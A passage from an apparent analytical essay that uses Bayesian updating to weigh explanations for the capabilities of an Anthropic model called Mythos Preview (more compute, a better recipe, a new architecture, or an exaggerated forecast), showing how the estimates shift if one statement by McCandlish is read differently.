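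The final probabilities are within five points of the starting ones, in part because two pieces of evidence partly offset each other. The price roughly doubles the odds of more compute over a better recipe, and Anthropic's statements then divide those odds by nearly three. The odds between a better recipe and a new architecture hardly change at any step, because almost everything public about Mythos would look the same under both. Someone who started at 30% for a new architecture would finish at 26%.

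The probabilities depend more on whether McCandlish's "most" includes Mythos Preview than on anything else in the table. If it does, a much bigger run becomes a poor explanation. Lowering the likelihood for "more compute" in the last row of evidence from 0.25 to 0.05 cuts that explanation's probability from 40% to 12%. The probability of a better recipe rises to 36%, of a faulty forecast or exaggeration to 40%, and of a new architecture to only 12%.
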